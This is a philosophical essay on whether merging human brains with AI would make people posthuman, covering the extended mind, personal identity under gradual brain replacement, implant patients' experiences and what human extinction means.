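A person whose brain was half replaced by chips would not be posthuman if the chips did exactly what the neurons had done, because no capacity would have grown. Bostrom's definition concerns what a being can do, whatever the being is made of. Turner and Schneider point out that chips might not preserve consciousness if they took over the parts of the brain that produce it. The person could then pass every memory test but be unable to enjoy anything. Bostrom counts enjoying life as a central capacity, so the person would have dropped below the human range in that respect. Schneider proposes to test whether chips preserve consciousness by observing patients who receive them and asking whether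 they have lost any part of their experience.

That leaves the phone and the implant, where the definitions give no answer until someone settles whose abilities the AI's abilities are.

### Whose ability is it?

The best-known argument for counting a device as part of a person's mind is in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Clark and Chalmers describe someone judging whether shapes on a screen would fit a socket. The person can rotate each shape in their head or press a button to rotate it on the screen. In the future, they might have a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Most people would agree that using the implant is thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why using the button isn't, since the implant and the computer do the same work and differ only in location. They argue that if a process would count as part of someone's thinking when it happens in the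 head, it also counts when it happens outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend this from thinking to belief. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her.

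Otto's notebook can count as part of his mind because it is reliably with him, he can easily get at what is in it, and he trusts it. A phone number on a poster across town would not meet these conditions. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* says that trusting the notebook means Otto automatically accepts what he reads in it and, arguably, that he also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down.

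Clark and Chalmers answer the worry that Otto might leave his notebook on a bus by pointing out that brains also fail, when their owners are asleep or drunk. They argue that what matters is having the resource generally available. In their view, nothing important would change if people always carried a pocket calculator or had one implanted. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* also reports the philosopher Kim Sterelny's worry that an enemy could slip false entries into the notebook, though Sterelny later softened this objection.

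A more basic objection is that a thing doesn't become part of someone just because they use it constantly. A rider depends on a horse from moment to moment, but the horse's legs don't become the rider's. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that supporters of "embedded" cognition accept that people rely heavily on their surroundings when they think, but deny that the surroundings are literally parts of their minds. On this view, Otto's notebook makes up for his poor memory but isn't part of his mind.

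Clark and Chalmers would ask the objector to name a difference between Otto and Inga that matters, other than that Otto's notebook is outside his skull. They also think their description is simpler, because it explains Otto's walk the way we explain Inga's, by what he wants and believes, without bringing in his beliefs about the notebook and what the notebook contains. This is persuasive about Otto, whose notebook holds things he already knew, but much less persuasive about a chatbot, whose answer to a new question is nothing the user ever believed or accepted. Chatbots also make mistakes, so a careful user checks their answers. The trust condition therefore has the awkward result that an AI is more fully part of a gullible user's mind than a careful user's.

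Clark's later writing suggests that he sees some of these difficulties. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about the extended mind using a database of 58 of Clark's publications. They compare the database to Otto's notebook and conclude that the chatbot does not qualify as an extended system. One difference evident from the design is that Otto looks things up himself, while Digital Andy's language model relies on a separate program to search the database and add the relevant passages to the question. Someone whose implant supplied an AI's conclusions without their looking for them would be more like Digital Andy than like Otto.

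Clark (2024) contrasted chatbots with brains in an earlier essay, *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*. Brains learn by acting on the world and seeing what happens, and some of their predictions, such as those behind hunger and thirst, help to keep the body alive. The chatbots of the time learned only from text and had no practical way to act on the world. AI agents now carry out tasks, so the point about action is out of date, though they still have no body to keep alive. But a person and an AI could be very different and still form one system. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes an earlier paper by Robert Wilson and Clark, which describes the inner and outer parts of such systems as usually "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

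Even if a person and an AI form one system, the third premise also requires that the system's abilities be the person's. Clark has argued that the organism, and above all the brain, remains the core and the most active part of any extended thinker. This is obviously true of Otto, whose notebook does nothing while it is shut, but it may not be true of someone connected to an AI that does most of the reasoning. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges Clark on this point and proposes the reverse arrangement, in which the thinking belongs to a machine and humans are its extensions.

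The abilities might also belong to a group of people and devices rather than to any individual. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with "distributed cognition", the study of how such groups do mental work together. For example, a ship's crew can navigate a harbour even if no sailor could do it alone. Schneider (2024) argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a "global brain network". Even if she is right, those people would not necessarily be brilliant themselves.

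Ordinary use of AI can already make it unclear whose work something is. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. For example, a writer might accept a sentence from an AI that they might have written themselves a moment later. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn of a more extreme outcome that they consider likely, in which AI replaces students' own thinking. A student who relies on AI in this way can hand in a good essay without learning to write better.

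### The phone and the implant

If access to an AI is enough to make its abilities the user's own, then anyone with a strong AI on their phone is already posthuman, because they can translate dozens of languages and work through problems in law, medicine and mathematics, which is more than any unaided person can do. The third premise is then true, but the second is unnecessary, because nobody needs an implant to become posthuman. The conclusion also matters less, because a society dominated by posthumans would be one run by people with phones, as ours already is.

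Suppose instead that access to an AI is not enough to make someone posthuman. If the phone user gets an implant connected to the same AI, they can think a question and receive the answer silently. This is quicker and doesn't require a screen or free hands. But they know no more law than before, and whatever stopped them from being posthuman when they used a phone still applies.

This dilemma is the main difficulty for the third premise. One way out would be to say that a device becomes part of a person once it is inside the body. Turner and Schneider draw a similar line for a different purpose, grouping phones, diaries and BCI devices as external artifacts and treating chips in the brain separately. But a device's location is a poor guide to whether an ability belongs to the person or the device, though it may matter a good deal for safety. Sewing a phone under someone's scalp would not make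 the phone's abilities theirs. Under this rule, the ultrasound interface that Merge Labs hopes to build would also count as external, like a phone or a diary, even if it exchanged far more information with the brain than Arbaugh's implant does.

Speed is a better candidate. The shape-turning example comes from the computer game Tetris, and Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Turning a piece through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the head takes about 1,000. Kirsh and Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a piece will fit, as well as to get it into position. Players used the button to help them think once it was faster than turning the piece in their heads. An implant that cut the time needed to consult an AI from twenty seconds to half a second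 might have the same effect, leading people to run half-formed ideas past the AI that they would never have bothered to type.

An implant that only speeds up access could change someone's habits of thought a good deal without necessarily enlarging their capacities. A Tetris player who relies on the button to rotate pieces gets higher scores but is no better at turning shapes in their head. Whether those scores reflect the player's own ability is the same question as whether an implant enlarges a person's own capacities.

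### What an implant would have to add

A more promising test is whether the person understands the AI's answers. In the early stages of the transformation Bostrom imagines, difficult material begins to make sense to you, you see connections you used to miss, and you can follow a long argument without getting lost. These are gains in understanding, and a person could receive better answers without them. Suppose two people with the same implant ask whether a theorem is true. One receives the verdict and a proof they can recite. The other sees why each step follows and notices that the same trick would solve a problem they gave up on last year. Only the second person has become better at mathematics. A device that improved understanding in this way would have to work with whatever brain activity understanding consists of, and engineers cannot yet write even a simple sentence into the brain.

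The person and the AI would also have to influence each other while the thinking was going on. Names and associations usually come to mind without a deliberate search, and an AI that was really part of someone's thinking would presumably contribute in the same unprompted way. But if the influence went only from the AI to the person, the person would be a spectator. Their doubts, aims and changes of mind would have to redirect the AI as it worked, and they would need to be able to reject what it offered.

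An AI would more plausibly count as part of a person if it had developed along with them. Clark and Chalmers point out that a growing brain adapts to the tools around it, so a child who grows up with writing comes to think partly on paper. An AI that had adapted to one person for twenty years, and was nearly useless to a stranger, would be much more like a part of them than a service that gives everybody the same answers. The person would also need to be able to keep the AI. A company can alter or withdraw an AI for all its users at once, whereas someone who wanted to tamper with Otto's notebook would have to get hold of it.

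None of these features depends on surgery, although it is hard to see how an AI could join in a thought as it formed without some direct link to the brain. A connection with all of these features would plausibly make someone posthuman if the resulting abilities went far enough beyond the human range. So the third premise is defensible if "deep enough" means a connection of this kind. But the second premise predicts only that many people will connect their brains to AI, and they could end up with just a faster chatbot. The argument fails if it relies on the faster chatbot in the second premise and the deeper connection in the third.

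A trader whose implant picks the right shares gets rich whether or not the skill is really theirs, so an advocate might answer that ownership doesn't matter for power. But a phone that picks the right shares would also make the trader rich, so this kind of power doesn't depend on having an implant.

### What counts as a step toward

"Greatly exceeding" has no precise threshold, and understanding and two-way influence come in degrees, so probably no single software update would make a person posthuman. That is why people often make the weaker claim that some device is a step toward a posthuman future, though that claim can mean several things.

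An implant can be a step toward posthumanity in the sense that it contributes to later technology. Turner and Schneider expect today's medical treatments to lead to tomorrow's enhancements, and Arbaugh's implant is a step in this sense because Neuralink learned from its loose threads how to place the next ones. But the electric battery was also a step in this sense, so contributing to a later technology doesn't show how close a device's user is to being posthuman.

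Being posthuman can also be a matter of degree. Bostrom writes of "initial steps towards becoming posthuman" that leave a person healthier and sharper but still within the natural human range. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, describes the transhuman as an intermediate form between human and posthuman, whose traits already exceed human capacities. How far along someone is depends on what is being measured. A person with chips in place of half their brain would be far along a scale of machine parts but might be no more capable than before. People have also worn glasses for centuries without going on to get telescopic eyes, so being partway along a scale doesn't mean that anyone will go further.

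Finally, a step can be a commitment that is hard to reverse, which is what people fear when they call something a slippery slope. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, also by Bostrom, describes "bioconservatives" who want broad bans on enhancement to prevent a slide toward a debased posthuman state. Anyone who makes this kind of argument needs to explain why an early step would make later ones more likely. The obvious explanation is dependence. People who hand some of their mental work to a device may get out of the habit of doing it themselves, and then hand over more. Worries about this kind of offloading go back at least to Socrates, but generative AI has greatly intensified them, according to New Scientist. TIME (2026) quotes Evan Risko, a psychologist who studies offloading, as saying that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

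The argument's conclusion is about where society is heading, so it needs this last meaning or something close to it. In that sense, an implant is not obviously a bigger step than relying on a chatbot. When the threads of Arbaugh's implant came loose, he lost control of his cursor, but his mind was the same as before. A student who has never written an essay without a chatbot might have more trouble giving it up. But the student has committed to depending on an AI, which could lead to either a greatly enlarged mind or an ordinary one, somewhat out of practice, with a very capable machine attached.

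## Whether the person survives the merging

Merging with AI deeply enough to become posthuman might end a person's life, and the posthuman would then be a replacement for that person. Turner and Schneider raise this worry with an imaginary shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design, which sells brain enhancements. Customers hear rumours of a bundle called "Merge", which would gradually augment all their mental functions and move those functions to the cloud over five years.

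Suppose a customer called Ruth chooses a slower plan. Each month an AI takes over 1% of her brain's functions, and a surgeon removes the neurons that performed them. After 100 months, all her thinking runs on machines. The plan comes in two versions. In the faithful version, each new part does exactly what the neurons did, so Ruth thinks and acts as she would have anyway. In the upgraded version, the AI does each job better, and her memory, interests and character change. Merging is supposed to make people more capable, so it would look like the upgraded version, but most philosophical arguments are about the faithful one.

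Whether Ruth is still alive is a separate question from how much she has changed. When people say that a soldier came home from a war a different person, they mean that his character changed, not that he died and a stranger took his place. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives the example of a molecule-for-molecule twin, who would have all your qualities but would still be somebody else, so if you died, the twin's survival would not save you.

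### Four theories of what a person is

Turner and Schneider list four theories, and Ruth's prospects depend on which is true.

According to brain-based materialism, a person is essentially the material of their brain and body, and thought can't move to a different material. Merge therefore kills Ruth in both versions. In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider calls this "brain drain" and says that if you replace too much of your brain with microchips, at some point you kill yourself, though she can't say at which point. But bodies replace their matter all the time. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract in Nautilus from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, quotes Kurzweil's remark that even long-lived neurons change all their molecules within a month. A materialist should therefore identify Ruth with a living organ rather than particular atoms. Ruth then survives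 the ordinary replacement of her molecules, but Merge still kills her because it destroys the organ.

On the soul view, Ruth is an immaterial thing that has a body. Turner and Schneider think her decision then depends on whether she has good reason to believe her soul would stay with the altered brain. It is hard to imagine what could count as a good reason, so this theory doesn't help her decide.

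Supporters of psychological continuity think that Ruth survives if her memories, beliefs, intentions and character continue in overlapping chains. She should survive the faithful version, provided that the new parts are conscious. The upgraded version is riskier because a drastic change in memory or personality could break the chain. Turner and Schneider also describe a stricter related theory, the narrative view of Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, on which a person must also be able to tell a connected story of their own life. If a device composes the story for its wearer, it is no longer an autobiography. On this view, Ruth's survival might be in doubt from the month in which the AI took over making sense of her past, even if she kept every memory.

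The last theory is that there is no self. Hume found only bundles of impressions, and the Buddha taught that there is no person to survive. A customer who agrees can ignore the question of survival and decide on other grounds, such as the happiness of future sentient beings. Schneider adds that the customer might want a more intelligent "successor". But a customer who no longer minds whether Merge is a replacement has not shown that it is a gradual transition.

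Philosophers disagree widely about what it takes for a person to survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological theory of personal identity, 17% a biological one, and 12% the view that identity is some further fact. Asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

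### Does slowness help?

Chalmers gives the best-known argument that a plan like Ruth's is safe. His example uses the same numbers, 1% a month for 100 months, with silicon circuits that do exactly what the neurons did. Applied to Ruth, the argument runs:

1. At the end of each month, Ruth is the same person as she was at the start of it.
2. If that is true of every month, then Ruth after 100 months is the original Ruth.
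3. So Ruth after 100 months is the original Ruth.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the first premise must believe that replacing some particular 1% of her brain kills her. Chalmers then shrinks the steps until each replaces a single neuron. If replacing one neuron could kill her, the ordinary death of a neuron might also be killing people without their noticing.

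This kind of argument can also prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and Merge kills Ruth a little at a time. Chalmers replies that the normal turnover of matter in our brains would then be killing us gradually too. That is a good answer to someone who objects only to the new matter, but a brain-based materialist objects that Merge, unlike metabolism, doesn't replace living tissue with more living tissue.

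Chalmers also argues that if Ruth stays conscious throughout, and no single replacement interrupts her experience, there is one stream of consciousness from beginning to end, and it is hard to believe that it belongs first to her and then to someone else. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and much less sure about faster methods.

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that we should be as confident of surviving scan-and-copy as gradual replacement. In scan-and-copy, technicians destroy a brain while scanning it and build an artificial one from the data. Wiley and Koene link the two procedures through a third, the instant replacement of every neuron. Weber sets out their reasoning in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. Gradual replacement would take around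 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second, but it could be made faster. It would be strange if one rate were fatal and a slightly slower one harmless, so speed makes no difference, and a person survives either all of these procedures or none. Wiley and Koene believe that people would survive all of them, but a pessimist can use the same argument to conclude that even a replacement spread over eight years is no safer than scan-and-copy.

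Weber begins his reply with an ordinary object, a car. If a garage replaces one worn part at each service, you still have the same car years later, but if it throws out every part on one day and assembles the same model from new ones, you have a new car. He explains the difference with *immanent causation*, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it belongs to the thing whose later states it helps cause.

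He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts. If a new part takes three months to become established and Ruth replaces one part a month, then after the first few months she always has three new parts and 97 established ones. At five a month she has 85 established parts, and at ten a month she has 70. If she replaces all 100 at once, she has none, and nothing of the old object is left to produce the next state of the new one. Replacing parts slowly matters because it gives each part time to become established.

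This is the best account of why a slow change might be safer, but Weber chose the three months for illustration, and a materialist will deny that silicon ever becomes an established part of a brain, however long it works there. He also accepts that at some intermediate speeds it may be indeterminate whether the person survives.

Weber's reply also makes moving to the cloud look like a bad idea. Suppose that in month 90 the company transfers its customers to new servers overnight. That single step would replace 90% of the hardware that does Ruth's thinking, which on Weber's account is close to the instant replacement that people don't survive, and the eight years she took over the move would not have helped her.

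### When the mind changes too

In the upgraded version, Ruth's psychology changes along with her hardware. Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment about changing both mind and body in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his "combined spectrum", surgeons could perform any one of a range of operations on you. At the near end, they replace none of your cells. At the far end, they destroy your body and make a replica of Greta Garbo at the age of 30 out of new matter. In the operations between, they replace some proportion of your cells so that the resulting person is partly like you and partly like Garbo, in mind as well as body. Parfit's operations are alternatives, while Ruth's upgrades follow one another over months, but they could take her through much the same range.

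The person at the far end is plainly not you. So either there is a sharp line, where a few cells make the difference between your life and your death, or there are cases in the middle where the question "Would that be me?" has no answer. Parfit could not believe there was a sharp line. He thought that once we know how much of someone's brain and psychology has carried over, there is nothing more to find out. Similarly, if a club closes and reopens years later with some of its old members, we can know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether it is the same club.

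Some philosophers defend sharp boundaries and think we just can't discover where they are. Another objection is more personal. If someone tells Ruth that the person she becomes in month 50 will be in agony, she wants to know whether she will feel it, and "there is no fact of the matter" doesn't seem to answer her question. Weber suggests that we resist this answer because we imagine our futures from the inside, and nobody can imagine half-having an experience. This may be a limit of our imagination that tells us little about survival.

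Parfit concluded that what matters is whether later people stand in the right psychological relations to us, not identity. He distinguished *connectedness*, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or still holding a belief, from *continuity*, which consists of overlapping chains of such links. A person can keep continuity while losing connectedness. If each month's upgrade changed a different 1% of Ruth's memories, beliefs and traits, she would keep at least 99% of what she had from one month to the next, so the chain would never break and she would still be continuous with her original self at month 100. But she would share only 70% with the original Ruth by month 30, half by month 50, and nothing by month 100.

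Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives piecemeal enhancement if each stage is continuous enough with the one before. Ruth passes that test. Yet Parfit held that connectedness is the more important relation, and by that standard she has little reason to look forward to month 100 as her own future. A slow pace can guarantee continuity but not connectedness, which depends on what the upgrades change. Ordinary ageing also wears connections away, and Parfit accepted that people may have less reason to care about their own distant old age, but most old people still remember something of their youth.

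The enhancer's best response to Parfit is to propose an upgrade that adds new abilities but leaves Ruth's memories and attachments alone. Whether that is possible depends on how much of a person's character comes from their limits. Much of Ruth's patience, for example, might come from having had to work things out slowly.

### If there were two Ruths

Once Ruth runs on machines, the company could copy her. Suppose it does in month 101. Both copies remember Ruth's childhood and expect to go home to her husband. They can't be one person, because they soon have different experiences, and neither has a better claim to be Ruth. So having Ruth's psychological pattern is not enough to make someone Ruth.

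Schneider makes the point with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays for a scan that is supposed to move him into an android body. He climbs out of the scanner still ill, and realises that a healthy android now has his memories and that he is going to die anyway. Chalmers argues from a similar case that if a digital copy of you is not you while you are still alive, it is hard to see how destroying you could turn it into you.

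One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is their closest continuer. On this view, a copy of you is you unless the original is still around. The drawback is that Ruth's survival could depend on whether somebody in another building had pressed a button.

A second reply adds the requirement that people follow an unbroken path through space and time, as they do when they walk to the letterbox. This correctly identifies the man in the scanner as Sullivan, but Schneider notes that it also rules out uploading as a way to survive. Ruth's case is less clear. She never jumps from one place to another, but in month 50 half of her thinking happens in her skull and half in a data centre, so she isn't all in one place. A review of *Artificial You* in The Philosophers' Magazine remarks that the added requirement provides no principled way to distinguish uploading, which people wouldn't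 survive, from minor gradual enhancements, which they presumably would.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best option is to treat copying as fission. On Parfit's view, Ruth is not identical to either copy, but her relation to each preserves what matters in survival. This makes the case somewhat less horrifying, though it leaves open questions such as who owns her house.

None of this shows that Ruth's slow plan would kill her, because the plan creates no second Ruth unless somebody decides to make one. But if she survives it, her pattern can't be the whole reason. Something else must make the person with that pattern Ruth rather than a copy, and the most promising candidate is the hardware continuity that Weber describes.

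### Consciousness and the chip test

Ruth could also lose her consciousness, which is a separate danger, since a copy of her might be fully conscious and still be someone else. Or the resulting system might have her memories and manner but experience nothing, in which case Turner and Schneider doubt that it would be a person.

Chalmers argues that consciousness would last through the faithful version. Ruth's experience would either stop suddenly, fade over many months, or stay. If it stopped suddenly, one could divide the step that ended it into smaller ones until replacing a single neuron, or part of one, took her from a full inner life to none, which he finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, there would be a month when she saw only in black and white. But her new parts do exactly what the neurons did, so she would still praise the red of the sunset and apparently believe what she said.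 Chalmers finds it hard to accept that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience.

People who think only living tissue can be conscious will say that Ruth would be wrong in just that way. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only parts that duplicate the neurons' work. It doesn't cover an AI that solves Ruth's problems by entirely different methods, which is the kind of AI people propose to merge with.

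Schneider proposes a chip test to get evidence instead of relying on intuition. In her example, you have a tumour in a region of the brain that supports consciousness. While you are awake, surgeons install a chip meant to do that region's work and ask whether anything has changed. You might say that the colours have gone, or your responses might stop in ways that suggest a loss of experience. Schneider calls either result a "substitution failure".

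A single failure would show little, because a different chip might work. If chips of every material and design failed, that would suggest AI can't be conscious. A success would be some evidence that the chip's material can support consciousness, and that a suitably arranged machine made of such chips could be conscious.

The test's weakness is that a pass depends on the patient's word. If a chip sends the surrounding neurons exactly the signals that the old tissue would have sent, those neurons will make the patient say the same things, whether or not any experience has been lost. A perfect chip will therefore always pass. A chip that fails doesn't duplicate the tissue's work, perhaps only because it was poorly engineered. Someone who already agrees with Chalmers that people couldn't be so mistaken about their experience can accept a pass as evidence, but a sceptic has no reason to. The test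 would still be useful to surgeons, since it could catch chips that noticeably dulled a patient's experience.

Turner and Schneider concede that no test of behaviour could tell Ruth whether she would survive, because a conscious upload or a duplicate would have all her memories and would sincerely believe that it was her.

### Does later approval count?

At the end, Ruth will probably say that Merge was the best decision she ever made. Agar, the critic of radical enhancement, thinks her saying so would not show that the change was good for the woman who signed up. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he discusses "transformative" changes, which alter people so much that they come to value their experiences and achievements quite differently.

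Imagine that Ruth has spent twenty years writing string quartets. After the upgrade, she grasps everything in them at once and finds them dull. She doesn't miss composing and would hate to go back. But she is judging by values the upgrade gave her, and by her old values she has lost what she cared about most. Someone can reasonably refuse a change like this beforehand, even if it would be just as reasonable to refuse to undo it afterward.

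An enhancer can answer that growing up is like this too. A six-year-old who loves toy trains might be appalled to learn that she will one day prefer tax law, but nobody thinks she should have a veto. Like Ruth before Merge, she is judging a life she can't yet understand, so her horror doesn't prove that the change would be bad for her, though her approval at forty may not prove that it was good.

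That is a fair reply, but children have few settled projects to lose, while Ruth is an adult who already has them. Her later approval seems more convincing if it rests on reasons that the earlier Ruth would have recognised, such as "I finally finished the piece I was stuck on" rather than "I no longer see why anyone writes music". A monthly plan does let Ruth reconsider while she still has nearly all her old values, but a hundred small approvals could still add up to a change she would never have agreed to at the start.

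### What patients with implants report

Nobody has had anything like Merge, but a few people have lived with an implant that ran on AI and described how it affected them. The most striking account is Rita Leggett's. She had had severe epilepsy since she was three, and the ethicist Frederic Gilbert said she could barely leave the house, according to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. She joined an Australian trial of a device that warned her when a seizure was likely. In The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she describes the device as though it were a partner, saying "We became one." When NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes. Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook published a case report on her in 2023.

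A case report covers a single patient, but Gilbert, Cook and colleagues had earlier interviewed six of the trial's fifteen patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded electrical activity, and software that had learned each patient's patterns sent forecasts to a handheld unit, which warned the patient with light or sound. The patient then decided what to do, such as taking medication or getting somewhere safe.

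Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One of these, Patient 1, didn't think the device had changed him or her as a person. Another, Patient 6 (probably Leggett, since the quotations match), said it was like an alien at first, but later "it became me". Patient 4 ignored the warnings. Patient 3, who had coped with epilepsy by pretending she didn't have it, found that the device was always beeping and always red. She felt constantly ill and out of control, and became depressed.

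Gilbert and his colleagues warn that six interviews can't support conclusions about patients in general, and that people may not accurately describe how they have changed. It is also hard to separate the direct effects of the implant from the effects of the relief it brings. A woman who can take a bath safely after decades of unpredictable seizures might well feel like a new person, and a drug that worked equally well could have made her feel the same way.

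The reports don't support any of the theories, but they are relevant to Ruth. Leggett's device gave her a forecast, which she read on a gadget. It replaced none of her brain and took no part in her thinking. If she could feel merged with such a device, feeling merged is poor evidence of having merged. And when she said that she had become someone new, she was describing a change of character, as people do when they say the same of soldiers. She remembered her earlier life and was glad to have left it behind, so on the psychological theory she was the same person throughout.

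The most worrying evidence comes from removing implants. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review of neural implant removal, describes patients who felt detached from themselves or saw themselves differently afterwards. One person who lost a seizure implant became confused, disoriented and anxious. According to the review, psychological continuity has no standard measure, so researchers can't yet say how much of it a patient has lost.

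### Deciding without an answer

Schneider recommends "metaphysical humility". Because philosophers disagree deeply about what a person is, buyers should distrust any promise that they will survive having their minds moved to a new material or drastically altered. She and Turner want a regulator such as the FDA to make sellers disclose the dispute, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They point to genetic testing, where many American clinics require patients to see a counsellor before the test and again when the results arrive.

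A drug company can run a trial and report how many patients had a stroke, but no trial of Merge could report how many customers had died and been replaced, because a replacement would give the same answers as a survivor. The leaflet could tell Ruth only that experts disagree about whether she would survive. That would still be worth telling her, since she might otherwise assume that the company had settled the matter. Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once their friends and relatives have had their brains gradually replaced and seem normal. He is probably right about what people will believe, but seeming normal wouldn't show that someone had survived, since a replacement would seem normal too.

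Turner and Schneider advise adding to the brain without replacing any of it. If Ruth's AI worked alongside her own neurons, she would avoid brain drain. They say that even this might not be safe if the changes were radical enough. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* goes further, proposing that nobody implant such devices without a medical reason until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind.

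Schneider told Horgan that she would stick to slow, biological enhancements, but that if a brain tumour left her with a month to live, she might take a chance on some chips and hope that brain drain did not set in.

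## When a gradual transition is a replacement of humanity

Whether a posthuman society would continue humanity or replace it depends on more than whether individuals survive. In about 120 years everyone alive today will be dead, and nobody calls that extinction, because other people will have taken their places. In the same way, Ruth and every other customer of Merge could die without humanity ending. They could also all survive and become beings whom some philosophers would not count as humanity.

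### How a species disappears

Biologists describe two ways one species can give rise to another. In *anagenesis*, a whole population changes over many generations until biologists give it a new name. In *cladogenesis*, a population splits into two branches that evolve separately. *Pseudoextinction* is when a species disappears but leaves descendants. The dodo left none, so it went extinct in the ordinary sense.

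It can be hard to tell whether a lineage changed or split. Palaeontologists long thought that *Australopithecus anamensis*, which lived in East Africa about four million years ago, had changed as a whole into *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton known as Lucy. In 2019 researchers described a skull from Ethiopia and argued that the two species overlapped for at least 100,000 years. If they were right, some of the older species survived after the newer one branched off.

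When a whole population gradually changes into a new species, no one has to lose anything. Every baby belongs to the same species as its mother, so the line between the old species and the new one is only a matter of naming. If the population splits instead, one branch can fare badly. People domesticated some aurochs, the wild cattle of Europe and Asia, and hunted the rest, and the last wild aurochs died in Poland in 1627. The aurochs has been very successful if measured by its number of living descendants, but those descendants are domestic cattle living on farms.

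Brain implants alone would neither change our species nor split it, because children don't inherit them. If everyone on Earth had one, their babies would still be ordinary *Homo sapiens*, and a generation that refused the surgery would be biologically the same as people before implants. For merging to end the species, people would also have to edit their children's genes, move their minds into machines or stop having children.

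### Extinction with successors

Émile Torres, who regards merging as a form of extinction, defines *terminal extinction* as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens* in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023). *Final extinction* adds the condition that we leave no successors. A pseudoextinction of humanity would therefore be terminal but not final, because we would leave successors.

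In an example from Torres, people alter their genes, and within one or two generations a new species of posthumans arises. The posthumans may also connect their brains to the internet through BCIs, and may no longer die of old age. The remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then die out. This is terminal extinction, because our species is gone for good, but not final extinction, because the posthumans succeed it. Without the genetic changes, people with BCIs would still belong to *Homo sapiens*, and no extinction of any kind would have happened.

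In a variation, computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines, and humans dwindle until nobody is left. Torres quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to a world in which machines had "usurped" the human race and called them its "artificial progeny". This extinction is also terminal but not final. Unlike the modified posthumans, who are our great-grandchildren, the machines are a separate line that we started. Torres's two terms don't distinguish between these cases, because Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. Even an AI that killed everyone for the atoms in their bodies would count as a successor, and Torres calls that case "a technological case of parricide".

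A third term, *normative extinction*, applies when our successors lack something they ought to have. Torres's main example is consciousness. A world could look just like ours, with concerts and laboratories, even though nobody in it had any experiences. Many people would say that such a world had no value and that leaving it behind would be as bad as leaving nothing. But the term doesn't specify what successors ought to have. Someone who thinks they ought to be human will count every posthuman future as normative extinction, while someone who asks only that they be conscious and kind will count very few.

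Torres uses these distinctions to argue that when prominent figures in AI warn of "human extinction", many of them fear only an end without worthy successors, and would see the loss of *Homo sapiens* itself as acceptable or even as progress. The evidence for this is mixed. Moravec was cheerful about our disappearance. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Torres also quotes, expects that reaching our potential would involve "us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", which implies that we would still exist afterward. The real disagreement is about whether the transformed beings would still be us.

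### What "humanity" means

The simplest definition of humanity is all living members of *Homo sapiens*. On that definition, humanity ends when the last of them dies. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that few people believe this when pressed, and she offers three cases in which the species survives but humanity seems to have ended.

In the first, which she calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it science, art and complex language. She adds that people might reach the same condition by depending on technology until they lost their intelligence. In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a world tyranny.

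Finneron-Burns also cites a scenario from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch and never learns that an earlier one existed. Frick says that the species would survive but that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. If he is right, being human depends partly on inheriting something from earlier generations.

Other philosophers don't define humanity by species. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". In his view, if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, the change would not necessarily be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what they had become. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord talks about humans because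 they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we gave rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would include them in humanity.

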